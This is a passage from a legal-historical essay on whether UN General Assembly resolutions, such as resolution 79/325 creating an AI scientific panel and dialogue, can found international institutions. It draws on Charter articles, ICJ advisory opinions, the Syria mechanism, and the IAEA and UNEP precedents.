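# Whether UN General Assembly resolutions on AI can found new international institutions

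## What a General Assembly resolution is, and how international bodies are founded

The General Assembly is the United Nations (UN) organ in which all 193 member states have one vote each. It acts mainly by adopting resolutions, which the UN's manual for editors defines as formal expressions of an organ's "opinion or will". Since March 2024 the Assembly has adopted several resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI). None of them obliges a state to do anything about AI, but one, adopted on 26 August 2025, created two new UN bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts (the Panel) and a yearly meeting on how to govern AI (the Dialogue). This is resolution 79/325, the 325th of the Assembly's 79th session, and its title begins *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

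A General Assembly resolution can found an institution even though no state has to obey it, because the Assembly does two different jobs. The book chapter *The General Assembly* describes them as high-level deliberation and administrative oversight of the UN system. When the Assembly deliberates, it gives states advice that they are free to ignore. When it administers, it runs the UN's own affairs, and its votes take effect there. The authority to create the two AI bodies came from this second job, not from the Assembly's earlier declarations about AI. That authority rests on the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. Resolution 79/325 mentions the Assembly's March 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI only by number, in an opening list of earlier texts, and the Assembly could have created the same two bodies without ever adopting that earlier resolution.

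### The Assembly's powers under the Charter

Most of the Assembly's work rests on Article 10 of the Charter of the United Nations, which lets it discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to member states, the Security Council, or both. That scope includes economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems, so the Assembly needed no special grant of authority to take up AI. Article 13 also requires it to start studies and make recommendations that promote international cooperation and the development of international law. Under Article 11, it may recommend principles on peace and security, including disarmament, but it must refer any question that calls for action to the Security Council, the 15-member organ with primary responsibility for peace.

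None of this gives the Assembly the power to legislate. UN members agree in Article 25 to "accept and carry out" the Security Council's decisions, but they made no such general promise about the Assembly's. Under Article 12, the Assembly also may not make recommendations on a particular dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. That limit will seldom affect general work on AI, but it might apply in a crisis over a particular AI-enabled attack.

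Unlike the General Assembly's recommendations, its budget decisions bind members. Under Article 17, the Assembly approves the UN budget and divides the cost among the members, who have to pay their shares. A member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote under Article 19, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work, includes the budget in a short list of matters on which the Assembly can bind states. The others are elections to the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, and the admission, suspension and expulsion of members. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, an explanation for students, says that only Security Council resolutions can be legally binding. That is right about the Assembly's recommendations to states, but it omits their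 obligation to fund the budget.

Article 22 is the most important provision for new institutions. It lets the Assembly set up "such subsidiary organs as it deems necessary for the performance of its functions". A subsidiary organ is a body inside the UN, below the six principal organs listed in Article 7. The Assembly judges what is necessary, but each new organ must serve the Assembly's own functions. Because the Assembly has no general power to command states, it cannot give such a power to an organ it creates.

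In resolution 79/325, the Assembly "Establishes, within the United Nations" the Panel and then the Dialogue, without citing any article of the Charter or using the words "subsidiary organ". Article 22 is still the natural legal basis, though the Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year, is an unusual organ.

Under Article 18, the Assembly decides "important questions" by two thirds of the members present and voting, and other questions by a simple majority. Important questions include recommendations on peace and security, the admission of members, and the budget. Creating a subsidiary organ is not on Article 18's list, so it needs only a simple majority unless the Assembly first decides to treat the matter as important. Funding the organ from the UN budget is a budgetary question and needs two thirds. Abstentions do not count as votes. If 60 states voted yes, 50 voted no and 83 abstained,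 the Assembly could create the organ with the support of fewer than a third of its members, but the same 60 votes would fall short of the 74 needed to fund it.

### How to read a resolution

By convention, a resolution is one long sentence whose subject is "The General Assembly". It begins with a preamble, whose clauses give the background and start with words such as "Recalling" or "Noting". Numbered operative paragraphs follow, each opening with a present-tense verb. To work out what a resolution does, a reader needs to know each verb and the person or body it is addressed to.

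The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions*, another guide for students, contains a mock resolution about chocolate that shows the difference. In it the Assembly "Encourages" member states to promote the eating of chocolate, "Decides" to declare 2020 the International Year of Chocolate, and "Requests" a report from the Secretary-General, the UN's chief administrator. If the Assembly had adopted this text, no state would have had to promote anything, because the paragraph for states is a recommendation. The other two paragraphs are internal decisions, which take legal effect within the UN. The year 2020 would have become the International Year of Chocolate in the UN calendar, and the Secretary-General would have had to write the report, because Article 98 of the Charter obliges the Secretary-General to perform the functions that the Assembly entrusts to that office.

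"Requests" is therefore close to an order when the Assembly addresses it to the Secretary-General, but only a request when it addresses it to a government. The same guide ranks some of the verbs by force, rising from "Requests" to "Calls upon", "Urges" and finally "Demands", which the Assembly rarely uses. The ranking reflects emotion, so a state that the Assembly "urges" to act has no more of a legal duty than one that it "encourages".

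The UN General Assembly used much of this vocabulary in resolution 79/325. It "Establishes" the two bodies, "Decides" when and where the Dialogue will meet, and "Requests" the Secretary-General to provide staff support from existing resources. It "Requires" candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, which is a condition for a seat and puts no duty on any government. It "Encourages" states and private donors to contribute money.

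The verbs in a resolution are only a guide to its legal effect. Krzysztof Skubiszewski, a jurist who studied the Assembly's resolutions for the Institute of International Law, titled one part of his work "Operative Words and their Inconclusiveness" (Skubiszewski (1985), in *Resolutions of the General Assembly of the United Nations*). Putting "decides" in front of a rule for governments would not turn the rule into law, because the Assembly would still lack the power to make it. Negotiators also compromise on wording to reach agreement, which can leave a text obscure or even apparently contradictory, according to the drafting guide.

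### Adoption without a vote

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, as it does with roughly 80% of its resolutions. Delegates negotiate the wording in advance. The presiding officer then asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the text passes. This is usually called consensus, which is easily mistaken for unanimity.

The secretariat of the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2007), compiled past advice from the UN's own lawyers on consensus. According to the lawyers, consensus means that no delegation formally objected. A state can put its reservations about a text on the record and still let it through. Any single state can insist on a vote, which breaks the consensus but doesn't defeat the resolution, which then passes or fails on the count. The lawyers also advised that the manner of adoption doesn't affect a text's legal status. A recommendation adopted by consensus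 is still a recommendation, and a body that the Assembly creates by a narrow majority has the same legal standing as one created without opposition.

On the day of adoption, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), took the consensus on the AI bodies as a sign of "broad support from the international community". It may have been, but the procedure alone cannot establish that. The UN's library lists the General Assembly resolution as "Adopted without vote". In one of the opinions that UNCITRAL collected, the lawyers observed that this phrase can cover delegations that do not feel closely associated with a text, whereas an express adoption "by consensus" suggests a joint effort to reach agreement. UN organs do not use the two terms consistently, so the wording is weak evidence of how much support the resolution had. The record does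 show that no state cared enough that day to force a vote.

Consensus matters more politically than legally. The Assembly cannot compel states to follow its recommendations, so its best way to get them to act is to secure their agreement on the wording. States that did not vote for a text are less likely to carry it out, but *The General Assembly* notes that states sometimes fail to take seriously even resolutions that their own representatives supported.

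### Subsidiary organs and treaty organisations

The UNPA Campaign's *How can a Parliamentary Assembly at the United Nations be established?* describes three ways to found a UN parliament: a General Assembly vote under Article 22 of the UN Charter, a new treaty between governments followed by an agreement with the UN, or an amendment to the Charter. An amendment would mean reopening the UN's founding treaty, so in practice the choice is usually between the first two. A new treaty creates a treaty organisation with its own legal personality.

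| | Subsidiary organ | Treaty organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | The Assembly, by resolution | States that negotiate and join a founding treaty |
| Who pays | UN members through the UN budget, voluntary donors, or both | Its own members, on the terms of the treaty |
| Whom its founding text binds | The UN's own organs and staff | The states that have joined |
| What it can demand of states | Cooperation only where they have agreed to it elsewhere; otherwise it can ask | Whatever the treaty provides, such as reports or dues |
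| How it ends | The Assembly abolishes it or lets its mandate (its tasks and powers) lapse | Its members dissolve it, under the treaty or by a new agreement |

The World Health Organization (WHO), for example, was founded by treaty. In its constitution, as printed in the Australian Government's *World Health Organization* (1947), the "contracting parties", meaning the states that join, establish the organisation. An interim commission first met in July 1946. According to the United Nations yearbook, WHO itself came into being on 7 April 1948, after 26 UN members had accepted the constitution. By joining WHO, governments take on duties that an Assembly vote could not impose. Under Article 61 of the constitution, in a copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, "Each Member shall report annually" on what it has done to improve its people's health, and under Article 62 it must also report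 on how it has acted on WHO's recommendations. No government took on a comparable duty when the Assembly created the AI Panel.

A subsidiary organ is quicker to set up and belongs from the start to an organisation that includes nearly every state, but it stays dependent on the Assembly. Under Rule 161 of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of procedure*, the Assembly's committee rules apply to the organ unless either the Assembly or the organ decides otherwise. The Assembly can also change the organ's mandate. The United Nations' *Article 22*, a record of UN practice for the first decade of this century, contains many renewals and changes of mandate. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly left itself free to decide whether the two AI bodies should continue, as part of the digital policy review it will hold in the session that opens in September 2027.

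That record also shows that the category has no sharp boundary. It omits committees created by treaties, such as the Human Rights Committee, even though they have links to the Assembly. It also omits some bodies that the Assembly created but that largely run themselves, such as the United Nations University. An Assembly vote can therefore create a body that has considerable independence but no authority over governments.

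### Specialised agencies and Article 59

Some treaty organisations, such as WHO, also have a formal tie to the UN, and the Charter calls these specialised agencies. Under Article 57, a specialised agency must be created by an agreement between governments and have wide international responsibilities in a field such as health, education or economic affairs. The Economic and Social Council then negotiates the terms of the relationship under Article 63, and the Assembly approves them. The agency does not become a subsidiary organ. For instance, the Assembly sets the UN's own budget but can only examine a specialised agency's administrative budget and make recommendations about it.

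The UN can start the process of creating a new agency without waiting for governments to propose one. Under Article 59 of its Charter, it "shall, where appropriate, initiate negotiations among the states concerned" to create any new specialised agency that its economic and social goals require. Article 60 gives this responsibility to the General Assembly and, under its authority, to the Economic and Social Council. The goals, set out in Article 55, include higher living standards, health, education, and respect for human rights. An agency to spread the benefits of AI would easily fit these goals, but a body to police military AI would be much harder to justify under them.

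The Assembly can also create a subsidiary organ solely to draft a treaty. In December 2000 it set up a committee to write a convention against corruption, and it later adopted the committee's text. It could use the same method for an AI agency's founding treaty, choosing the forum, setting the timetable and approving a draft by resolution. The agency still could not demand anything of a government until that government joined the treaty, and any government could decline to join.

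## How the law on the Assembly's power to create bodies was settled, 1949 to 2016

The Charter lets the Assembly create subsidiary organs but sets no clear limit on the powers it may give them. Under Article 96, the Assembly and the Security Council may ask the International Court of Justice (the Court) for an advisory opinion on any legal question. These opinions are not binding, but UN organs and governments rely on them heavily because the UN has no other court that can interpret the Charter for all its members. Five opinions given between 1949 and 1996 settled most of the law on the Assembly's power to create bodies, and a vote on Syria in 2016 reopened part of it.

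### Implied powers and legal personality

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. That December the Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could bring an international claim against a state responsible for harm to one of its agents, seeking compensation for both the UN's losses and the victim's. Governments traditionally brought such claims on behalf of their own nationals, and the Charter had no provision on claims by the UN.

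The International Court of Justice (1949), in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*, answered yes to both questions. It first found that the UN has legal personality, meaning it can hold rights and duties under international law in its own name. The Court inferred this from the organs and tasks that members had given the UN, and from their promise in the Charter to assist it. The UN has only the rights and duties that fit its purposes and functions, unlike a state, which has all those that international law recognises.

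The Court based the UN's right to claim for the victim on implied powers, because legal personality alone did not prove that right. Implied powers are those the Charter does not mention but the UN must have because they are "essential to the performance of its duties". The Court reasoned that the UN was sending people to dangerous places, and that they could not work independently if they had to rely on their own governments for protection. The UN therefore had to be able to protect them, including by claiming on their behalf. The Court also thought it unworkable for 58 or more foreign ministries to act together on each claim.

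A subsidiary organ is part of the UN and can act through the UN's legal personality, so it can hire staff and sign contracts without its own founding treaty. Implied powers also let the Assembly create some bodies that the Charter's drafters did not foresee in 1945. But the power must be essential to a duty the UN already has, so a government that wants a new AI agency would have to show more than that the agency would be useful.

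### A tribunal that could bind the Assembly

An early dispute over how far implied powers went concerned the UN Administrative Tribunal, which the Assembly had created in 1949 to hear complaints from UN staff about their contracts. In 1953 the Secretary-General asked for $179,420 to pay compensation the tribunal had awarded in eleven cases. Some governments objected, and the Assembly asked the Court whether it had the right to refuse to pay.

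The International Court of Justice (1954) advised in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal*, by nine votes to three, that the General Assembly had no right to refuse to give effect to the tribunal's awards. The Court relied on the tribunal's statute, which the Assembly itself had adopted. The statute made judgments "final and without appeal", allowed the tribunal to order the Secretary-General to reverse a decision, and barred the Assembly from dismissing a tribunal member unless all the other members agreed. An advisory committee has no such powers, so the Court concluded that the tribunal was a real court whose judgments bound both parties to a case. The parties were the employee and the UN as a whole, since the Secretary-General signs staff contracts on the UN's behalf. A judgment that bound the UN also bound the Assembly, as one of its organs.

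The harder question was where the Assembly got the authority to create a tribunal for staff, which the Charter does not mention. The Court applied its reasoning from 1949. The UN is immune from suit in national courts, so without a tribunal its employees would have had no court to hear their claims. The Court found this hard to reconcile with the UN's aim of promoting justice for individuals, and it held that a tribunal was essential for the Secretariat to work well. The Assembly was the right organ to create it because Article 101 lets the Assembly make regulations for UN staff and Article 22 lets it set up subsidiary organs.

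Several governments accepted all this but argued that the Assembly could not bind itself, because it controls the budget. The Court replied that the power to approve the budget did not entitle the Assembly to refuse any item it chose, because some spending meets obligations the UN has already taken on. Opponents also argued that a subsidiary organ cannot bind the organ that created it. The Court rejected this because the Assembly had no judicial functions to hand over. It "was not delegating the performance of its own functions" but using its power to regulate staff relations, much as a parliament may set up courts that can rule against it.

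The Assembly could still change the tribunal's statute for later cases or abolish the tribunal. According to the United Nations, in December 2007 the Assembly set up a two-level system to replace it, with a Dispute Tribunal and an Appeals Tribunal.

Judge Green Hackworth dissented from the 1954 opinion over the source of the Assembly's power. He thought Article 22 was the Assembly's only authority for creating organs, and that it covered only organs that help the Assembly with its own functions. He took "subsidiary" to mean auxiliary, so the Assembly had to remain free to accept, modify or reject whatever such an organ did. His reading fits the words of Article 22 rather well. Its practical weakness is that staff would have had a tribunal whose awards their employer's governing body could overturn.

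The majority's view prevailed. Under it, the Assembly can create a body with final authority as long as an article of the Charter gives the Assembly power over the subject. The Assembly could probably set up a board to make final decisions on how UN staff use AI systems at work. It could not give a board the same authority over a company or a ministry, because no article lets the Assembly make rules for either.

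### Who pays, and who has to agree

In 1956, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, the Assembly created the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) to supervise the ceasefire. In 1960 the Security Council authorised a second operation, in the Congo. The Assembly charged members for much of the cost of both operations. It set aside $100 million for the Congo for the first ten months of 1961. Some members, including the Soviet Union and France, refused to pay. In December 1961 the Assembly asked the Court whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 requires members to bear.

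In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the International Court of Justice (1962) advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs of both operations were expenses of the UN. The objectors had argued that only the Security Council can order action to keep the peace and that the Assembly can only recommend, so it would be odd to make states pay for carrying out a recommendation they were free to ignore. The Court answered that the Assembly's powers "are not merely hortatory", meaning that the Assembly can do more than urge. Some of its decisions take legal effect by themselves, such as suspending a member or dividing the UN's expenses among the members. The Court read the "action" that Article 11 reserves to the Council as coercive action, such as an order to an aggressor. It regarded setting up commissions and other bodies as a normal part of the UN's work.

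In the same opinion the Court set the limit that matters most for new institutions. It said the Assembly may create subsidiary organs for investigation, observation and supervision, but the way such an organ operates "depends on the consent of the State or States concerned". The Secretary-General had told the Assembly that it could form UNEF with the consent of the governments that supplied troops, but could not station the force in any country without that country's consent. Egypt agreed to host the force but withdrew its consent in May 1967, and the force left.

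The Court also made it hard to challenge a new body as unlawful. The Court presumes that a step is within the UN's powers if the UN can fairly present it as serving one of the Charter's purposes. Each organ has to judge its own jurisdiction, at least at first, because the Charter provides no procedure for striking down an organ's acts. Governments drafting the Charter did not accept proposals to give the Court the final say on what the Charter means. A state that thinks an AI body exceeds the Assembly's powers can therefore vote against it and protest, but it cannot sue. It also cannot ask the Court for an opinion by itself, because the request needs a majority in the Assembly.

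The opinion left the Assembly to choose how to raise the money. It may charge members on the usual scale, draw up a special scale, rely on voluntary contributions, or combine these. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice of Britain, in his separate opinion, regretted that the Court had decided only whether the costs were UN expenses and had not declared what each member therefore owed. In practice, collecting the money was the bigger problem. The Soviet Union and France kept refusing to pay for peacekeeping, and the Assembly never took away their votes, although Article 19 provides for that penalty. The opinion gives a new body a legal claim on members' money if the Assembly puts it in the budget, but that claim is harder to enforce when the members who object are powerful.

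### When a resolution changes the law outside the UN

Certain Expenses concerned decisions about the UN's own affairs, but in 1966 the Assembly tried to change the legal position of a territory. South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The Assembly declared the mandate at an end because South Africa had broken its terms, including by imposing apartheid. When South Africa did not leave, the Security Council called its presence illegal and in 1970 asked the Court what legal consequences followed for states.

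South Africa objected that the Assembly could only recommend, and so could not have ended the mandate. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa*, the International Court of Justice (1971) accepted that the Assembly can in principle only make recommendations to states, but held that in specific cases within its competence it may adopt resolutions that decide a legal question or have operative effect. The Assembly was competent here because the UN had taken over the League's supervision of the mandate, and the supervisor could end the mandate for a serious breach, much as a party can end a treaty. The Court advised by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw, and by 11 to 4 that UN members had to treat its presence as illegal.

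The Court noted that the Assembly lacked the power to make South Africa leave the territory and had therefore turned to the Security Council. The Assembly had also created a council in 1967 to administer the territory until independence, but South Africa did not let it in. The precedent is also narrow, because the Assembly's authority came from one particular mandate. No state has placed its AI industry under UN supervision, so the Assembly has no comparable mandate to terminate.

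A resolution can also lead to law more gradually, through custom. Customary international law binds states without a treaty. It requires a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the practice is legally required. Governments commonly roll out a red carpet for a visiting president, but they regard this as a courtesy, so no custom arises. They also refrain from arresting foreign ambassadors and believe the law forbids such arrests, so this practice counts as custom.

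In December 1994 the Assembly asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Since 1961 it had adopted resolutions calling their use illegal, and some governments argued that these resolutions proved a customary ban. In its 1996 opinion on the *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the Court agreed that a resolution can be evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief among states that a rule is law, even though the resolution is not binding. This depends on what the resolution contains, how states adopted it, and whether they regarded its contents as law. A series of resolutions can also show the belief developing over time. The nuclear resolutions did not establish this belief, because many states had voted against them or abstained, and the nuclear powers and their allies still relied on deterrence. The Court took the resolutions as a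 sign of deep concern but found no customary rule that specifically banned the weapons.

The vote and the wording can therefore matter legally, but only as evidence of what states believe. That evidence may help establish a rule of conduct, but it cannot found an institution, because an institution needs an organ or a group of states to appoint people and pay them. Whether the AI resolutions meet the 1996 standard depends on their texts.

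On the same day, the Court declined to answer a similar question from the World Health Organization because the legality of nuclear weapons lay outside that agency's functions. The Assembly has a far wider remit than any specialised agency, which helps explain why proposals for new bodies so often start there.

### The Syria mechanism

By 2016 the war in Syria had produced a large body of evidence of atrocities and almost no prospect of an international trial. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, and Russia and China had vetoed a Security Council proposal to refer the situation to the court's prosecutor. On 21 December 2016 the Assembly adopted resolution 71/248, which created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to collect and analyse evidence, identify suspects and prepare case files. The Mechanism cannot prosecute anyone, so its files are for use in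 national, regional or international courts that have jurisdiction.

The vote was 105 in favour and 15 against, with 52 abstentions, and 21 members did not vote. *The role of the United Nations General Assembly in advancing accountability* (Ramsden, 2021), a doctoral thesis in law, sets out the objections. In a note of February 2017, Russia argued that the Assembly had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, because it cannot create an organ with more power than it has. Russia said that weighing evidence and preparing files to the standard of a criminal court is a prosecutor's work, and that the Charter gives the Assembly no such function. It also objected that the mechanism would operate without Syria's consent. Syria complained that the mechanism undermined its own jurisdiction, and Bolivia argued that only the Security Council could set up a body of this kind.

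Ramsden replies that the objectors confuse preparing a case with bringing one. The mechanism cannot charge, arrest or try a suspect, and Syria's courts remain free to punish the same crimes. He sees it as a commission of inquiry with a more specific task. The Assembly had created or supported such inquiries in nine earlier situations, from Greece in 1947 to Afghanistan in 1999. In the early decades, governments disputed whether the Assembly could do so against the wishes of the state under investigation, but he writes that by 2021 no one seriously disputed this.

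Ramsden also points to earlier resolutions that came close to prosecution. In 1986 the Assembly called for case files on those most responsible for apartheid, by 128 votes to 1 with 27 abstentions. It later supported prosecutions in Cambodia and Guatemala, but both governments had consented, so those two cases do little to answer Russia's objection. The 1986 resolution is the better precedent because South Africa had not consented.

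This defence is strained where Ramsden says that the mechanism ultimately serves the Assembly by informing its debates and recommendations, as an ordinary inquiry does. The mechanism's main product is a file for a prosecutor, which the Assembly may never see. It is easier to defend the mechanism as a way to help states cooperate over prosecutions, as the Assembly has encouraged them to do since 1946.

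Nobody has shown that states must help the mechanism. The lawyer Blaine Sloan argued that creating a subsidiary organ is UN "action", and members promised in Article 2(5) to give such action "every assistance". According to Ramsden, most lawyers apply that promise only to action by the Security Council, and UN inquiries have generally treated cooperation as voluntary. The mechanism warned in 2018 that a refusal to cooperate might affect its ability to collect evidence.

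### Can the Assembly give a body powers that it lacks?

Russia's principle conflicts with *Effect of Awards*, in which the Court allowed the Assembly to create a tribunal that could try cases, even though the Assembly itself cannot. Hackworth had argued something close to Russia's position, and the Court rejected it. In a later opinion, which Ramsden quotes, the Court repeated that it would not read the power to create subsidiary organs restrictively.

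A narrower version of the objection survives. In 1954 the Court traced the Assembly's power to create the tribunal to Article 101, under which the Assembly can make binding rules for UN staff. It did not hold that the Assembly may create any body it likes. The Assembly has no rule-making power over crimes committed in Syria. It can discuss, study and recommend, and a body founded on those powers can gather facts and offer them to others but cannot compel anyone. The mechanism stays within that limit, but would have exceeded it if the Assembly had let it summon witnesses or search buildings in Damascus.

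Some lawyers would go much further. Ramsden argues that the Assembly could establish a criminal tribunal without the consent of the state where the crimes took place, and even oblige other states to cooperate with it. Rebecca Barber, whose work he discusses, finds a basis for such a tribunal in the Assembly's record of creating peacekeeping forces and inquiries. Ramsden points out that none of those bodies had coercive powers, so they are poor precedents for a tribunal that would. The other legal bases he considers include Article 55, under which the UN promotes respect for human rights, and universal jurisdiction, the doctrine that any state may try certain grave crimes wherever they happened. The argument from universal jurisdiction is that if each state can try these crimes alone, states can pool that power and have the Assembly exercise it for them.

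*Effect of Awards* is weaker support for the Assembly's power to create a war crimes tribunal than it seems. The 1949 tribunal decided disputes between the UN and its staff, whose contracts included the right to go to the tribunal, whereas a war crimes suspect has made no such agreement. A duty to "promote" human rights is also a much weaker basis for creating a tribunal than a power to make staff regulations. The appeals judges of the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Security Council had created, contrasted the Council's powers with the Assembly's and took the view that the Assembly could not have created such a tribunal.

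Universal jurisdiction is the more promising basis, because it starts from powers that states already have. But the states that pooled their jurisdiction at Nuremberg did so by treaty. Even if a resolution could replace the treaty, Ramsden accepts that the doctrine does not clearly oblige other states to hand over suspects or evidence, so he has to find another source of that duty. The idea has little to offer on AI, because no state has a recognised right to police AI development worldwide that it could pool with others.

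Ramsden's remaining argument is that the Charter's meaning can change. If the membership as a whole accepts a broader reading of an article, that acceptance may count as an agreement on how to interpret the treaty. This is plausible, and it would give near-unanimous resolutions a legal weight that narrowly passed ones lack. But general acceptance is hard to achieve. Ramsden concedes that the 105 votes for the Syria mechanism did not amount to it by themselves, so he relies on earlier practice. And if nearly every state, including those with the most to lose, had accepted a new duty to cooperate, they could probably have signed a treaty as well.

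### A two-step test

For any proposed body, these cases come down to two questions.

1. Does the task fall within the Assembly's functions?
2. Does the body need something that only consenting states can give, such as legal duties, access to facilities, or funds outside the UN budget?

The Assembly's remit is so broad that it usually covers a proposed body's work. It easily covers studying a technology, convening governments and reporting on risks. It would not cover licensing AI models, because the Assembly has no power to license anything outside the UN.

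The second question determines how much a resolution can achieve alone. The Assembly can vote to give a body staff, experts, meeting rooms and a share of the UN budget. It can also create a body that needs more than this, but that body will depend on what each state agrees to supply. States can agree through a treaty, through a separate arrangement with the UN, or informally, by granting access or sending money. Informal consent is quicker to get but easier to withdraw, as happened when Egypt withdrew its consent to UNEF's presence.

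Suppose the Assembly created an office to inspect large data centres for dangerous AI training runs. Inspection to support the Assembly's work on peace and security would probably pass the first step, because the Court counted investigation and observation among the functions that subsidiary organs may serve. The office would still have to ask each government for entry. A government that refused would not breach any duty created by the resolution, and the inspectors could only report the refusal to the Assembly.

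## Earlier UN resolutions that led to institutions, and some that did not, 1946 to 2024

Atomic energy is a useful first case for asking when a resolution leads to a working institution, because the General Assembly took it up twice, with the same two governments at the centre, and got opposite results. The Assembly's first attempt to control atomic energy failed. Years later, governments signed a treaty giving international inspectors the right to enter nuclear plants, as they do today.

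### Atomic energy, 1946 to 1957

The Assembly unanimously adopted its first resolution, 1 (I), on 24 January 1946, creating the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The members of the Security Council, along with Canada, sat on the commission to propose ways to control atomic energy and eliminate atomic weapons. The Soviet Union had insisted that the commission work under the direction of the Security Council, where Soviet representatives had a veto.

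In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium supplies. A US committee had concluded that inspection alone would not work while governments ran their own plants. Baruch added punishments for violators that no government could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the weapons by treaty first, destroy them within three months, and only then discuss controls.

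Fischer, who wrote a history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thinks Stalin would never have accepted such a transfer of power and was already building a bomb as fast as he could. The American position was not much more flexible. In July 1946, while the commission was debating Baruch's plan, Congress barred sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until effective safeguards existed. A year later the Soviet Union proposed a system of reporting and inspection similar to the one many states accepted two decades afterwards, but the United States and its allies rejected it as inadequate. The commission stopped work at the end of 1949, after about 200 sessions.

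By November 1949 the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb. The UN General Assembly was still warning that month, in *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly at its 254th plenary meeting* (1949), that the danger would last as long as states kept atomic facilities "under their individual control", but it could not make them give up that control.

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan to the Assembly, under which governments would give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new agency to store and share out for peaceful uses. According to the US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, which officials drafted for the agency's founding conference, he presented it as an advantage that work could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection.

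Moscow again wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first. It also objected, with good reason, that power reactors produce weapon material as a by-product, so spreading them would spread the means to make bombs. Fischer quotes Gerard Smith, an American official who had to explain to his own Secretary of State that the Soviet foreign minister understood the technology better. The Americans could answer only that "ways could be found" to stop the spread. In May 1954 they told Moscow that they would found the agency with or without Soviet participation.

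On 4 December 1954, in resolution 810 (IX), the Assembly "expressed the hope" that governments would set up the agency without delay, but this did not create an institution. The UN's library lists the relevant part, the UN General Assembly's *Concerning an international atomic agency* (1954), as adopted without a vote. Physics Today's *Atoms for Peace Proposal* (1955) reported that the whole Soviet bloc had voted for the resolution, even though the Assembly had defeated the bloc's amendment to put the agency under the Security Council. In the same resolution, the Assembly also made an internal decision to hold a scientific conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The conference brought about 1,500 delegates to Geneva in August 1955, and Fischer credits it with persuading many governments to start nuclear programmes and take an interest in the agency.

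The United States, Britain and six other countries, most of them uranium producers, negotiated a draft text in Washington, outside the UN. They intended to found the agency first and invite everyone else later. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and pledged 50 kg of uranium-235.

That autumn the Assembly debated how much say it should have. The committee's report, *Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (UN General Assembly, 1955), records that India and five other countries proposed that the Assembly should approve the agency's constitution. After the committee backed a Western text by 53 votes to none, with 6 abstentions, they did not press their proposal to a vote. The debate still changed the negotiations. The Western text welcomed invitations to Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union to join the drafting group, and the sponsors agreed to invite all UN members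 to a final conference. The developing countries then used their seats in the drafting group to tie the agency more closely to the UN, and India devised the regional formula that still governs seats on the agency's board.

Eighty-two states took part in the final conference, and 70 of them signed the Statute on 26 October 1956, according to *Atoms for Peace*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, two years and eight months after resolution 810.

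Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, wrote that the most significant feature of the talks was that they succeeded, and pointed to the "measure of agreement" between the United States and the Soviet Union. Stalin's death had made that agreement easier, as had the Statute's modest demands. A government that joined took on only one legal obligation, to pay its share of the costs. It had to accept safeguards (inspections and accounting for nuclear material) only if it received help through the agency or asked for them.

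The agency also developed differently than planned. The bank of nuclear material remained minor because many members of Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly. Inspection became central only after 1970, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" therefore draw on two treaties, the one that founded the agency and the one that made inspection a general duty, which came into force 13 years later.

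### An environment programme created in a day

The IAEA needed a treaty because its founders wanted it to hold nuclear material, inspect plants and raise its own dues. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) needed none of these powers, so a General Assembly resolution was enough. In June 1972 the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm proposed the new body in its *Resolution on Institutional and Financial Arrangements* (1972). The Assembly created it on 15 December through resolution 2997 (XXVII), by 116 votes to none with 10 abstentions.

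Nearly every paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *Institutional and financial arrangements for international environmental co-operation* (1972) decides a matter internal to the UN. The Assembly set up a Governing Council of 58 states, a small secretariat under an Executive Director, and a fund. At the same meeting it elected the 58 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and chose Maurice Strong, the Secretary-General's nominee, as Executive Director.

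The council may recommend policies to governments, guide the UN's environmental programmes and review the state of the world's environment. It has no authority over any government, and the Assembly acknowledged in the preamble that responsibility for protecting the environment "rests primarily with Governments". The regular UN budget pays for the council's meetings and the small secretariat, while the projects depend on the fund, to which governments contribute voluntarily.

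A body with so little power can still have a large effect if it gets governments to bind themselves. UNEP organised the negotiations that led to the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments have phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. UNEP's weakness is that it depends on voluntary contributions from a fairly small group of donors. For years France and others wanted to turn it into a specialised agency with its own treaty and compulsory dues. At the Rio conference of 2012 governments settled for giving every UN member a seat on UNEP's governing body, which the Assembly could do by vote.

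### An organisation founded twice

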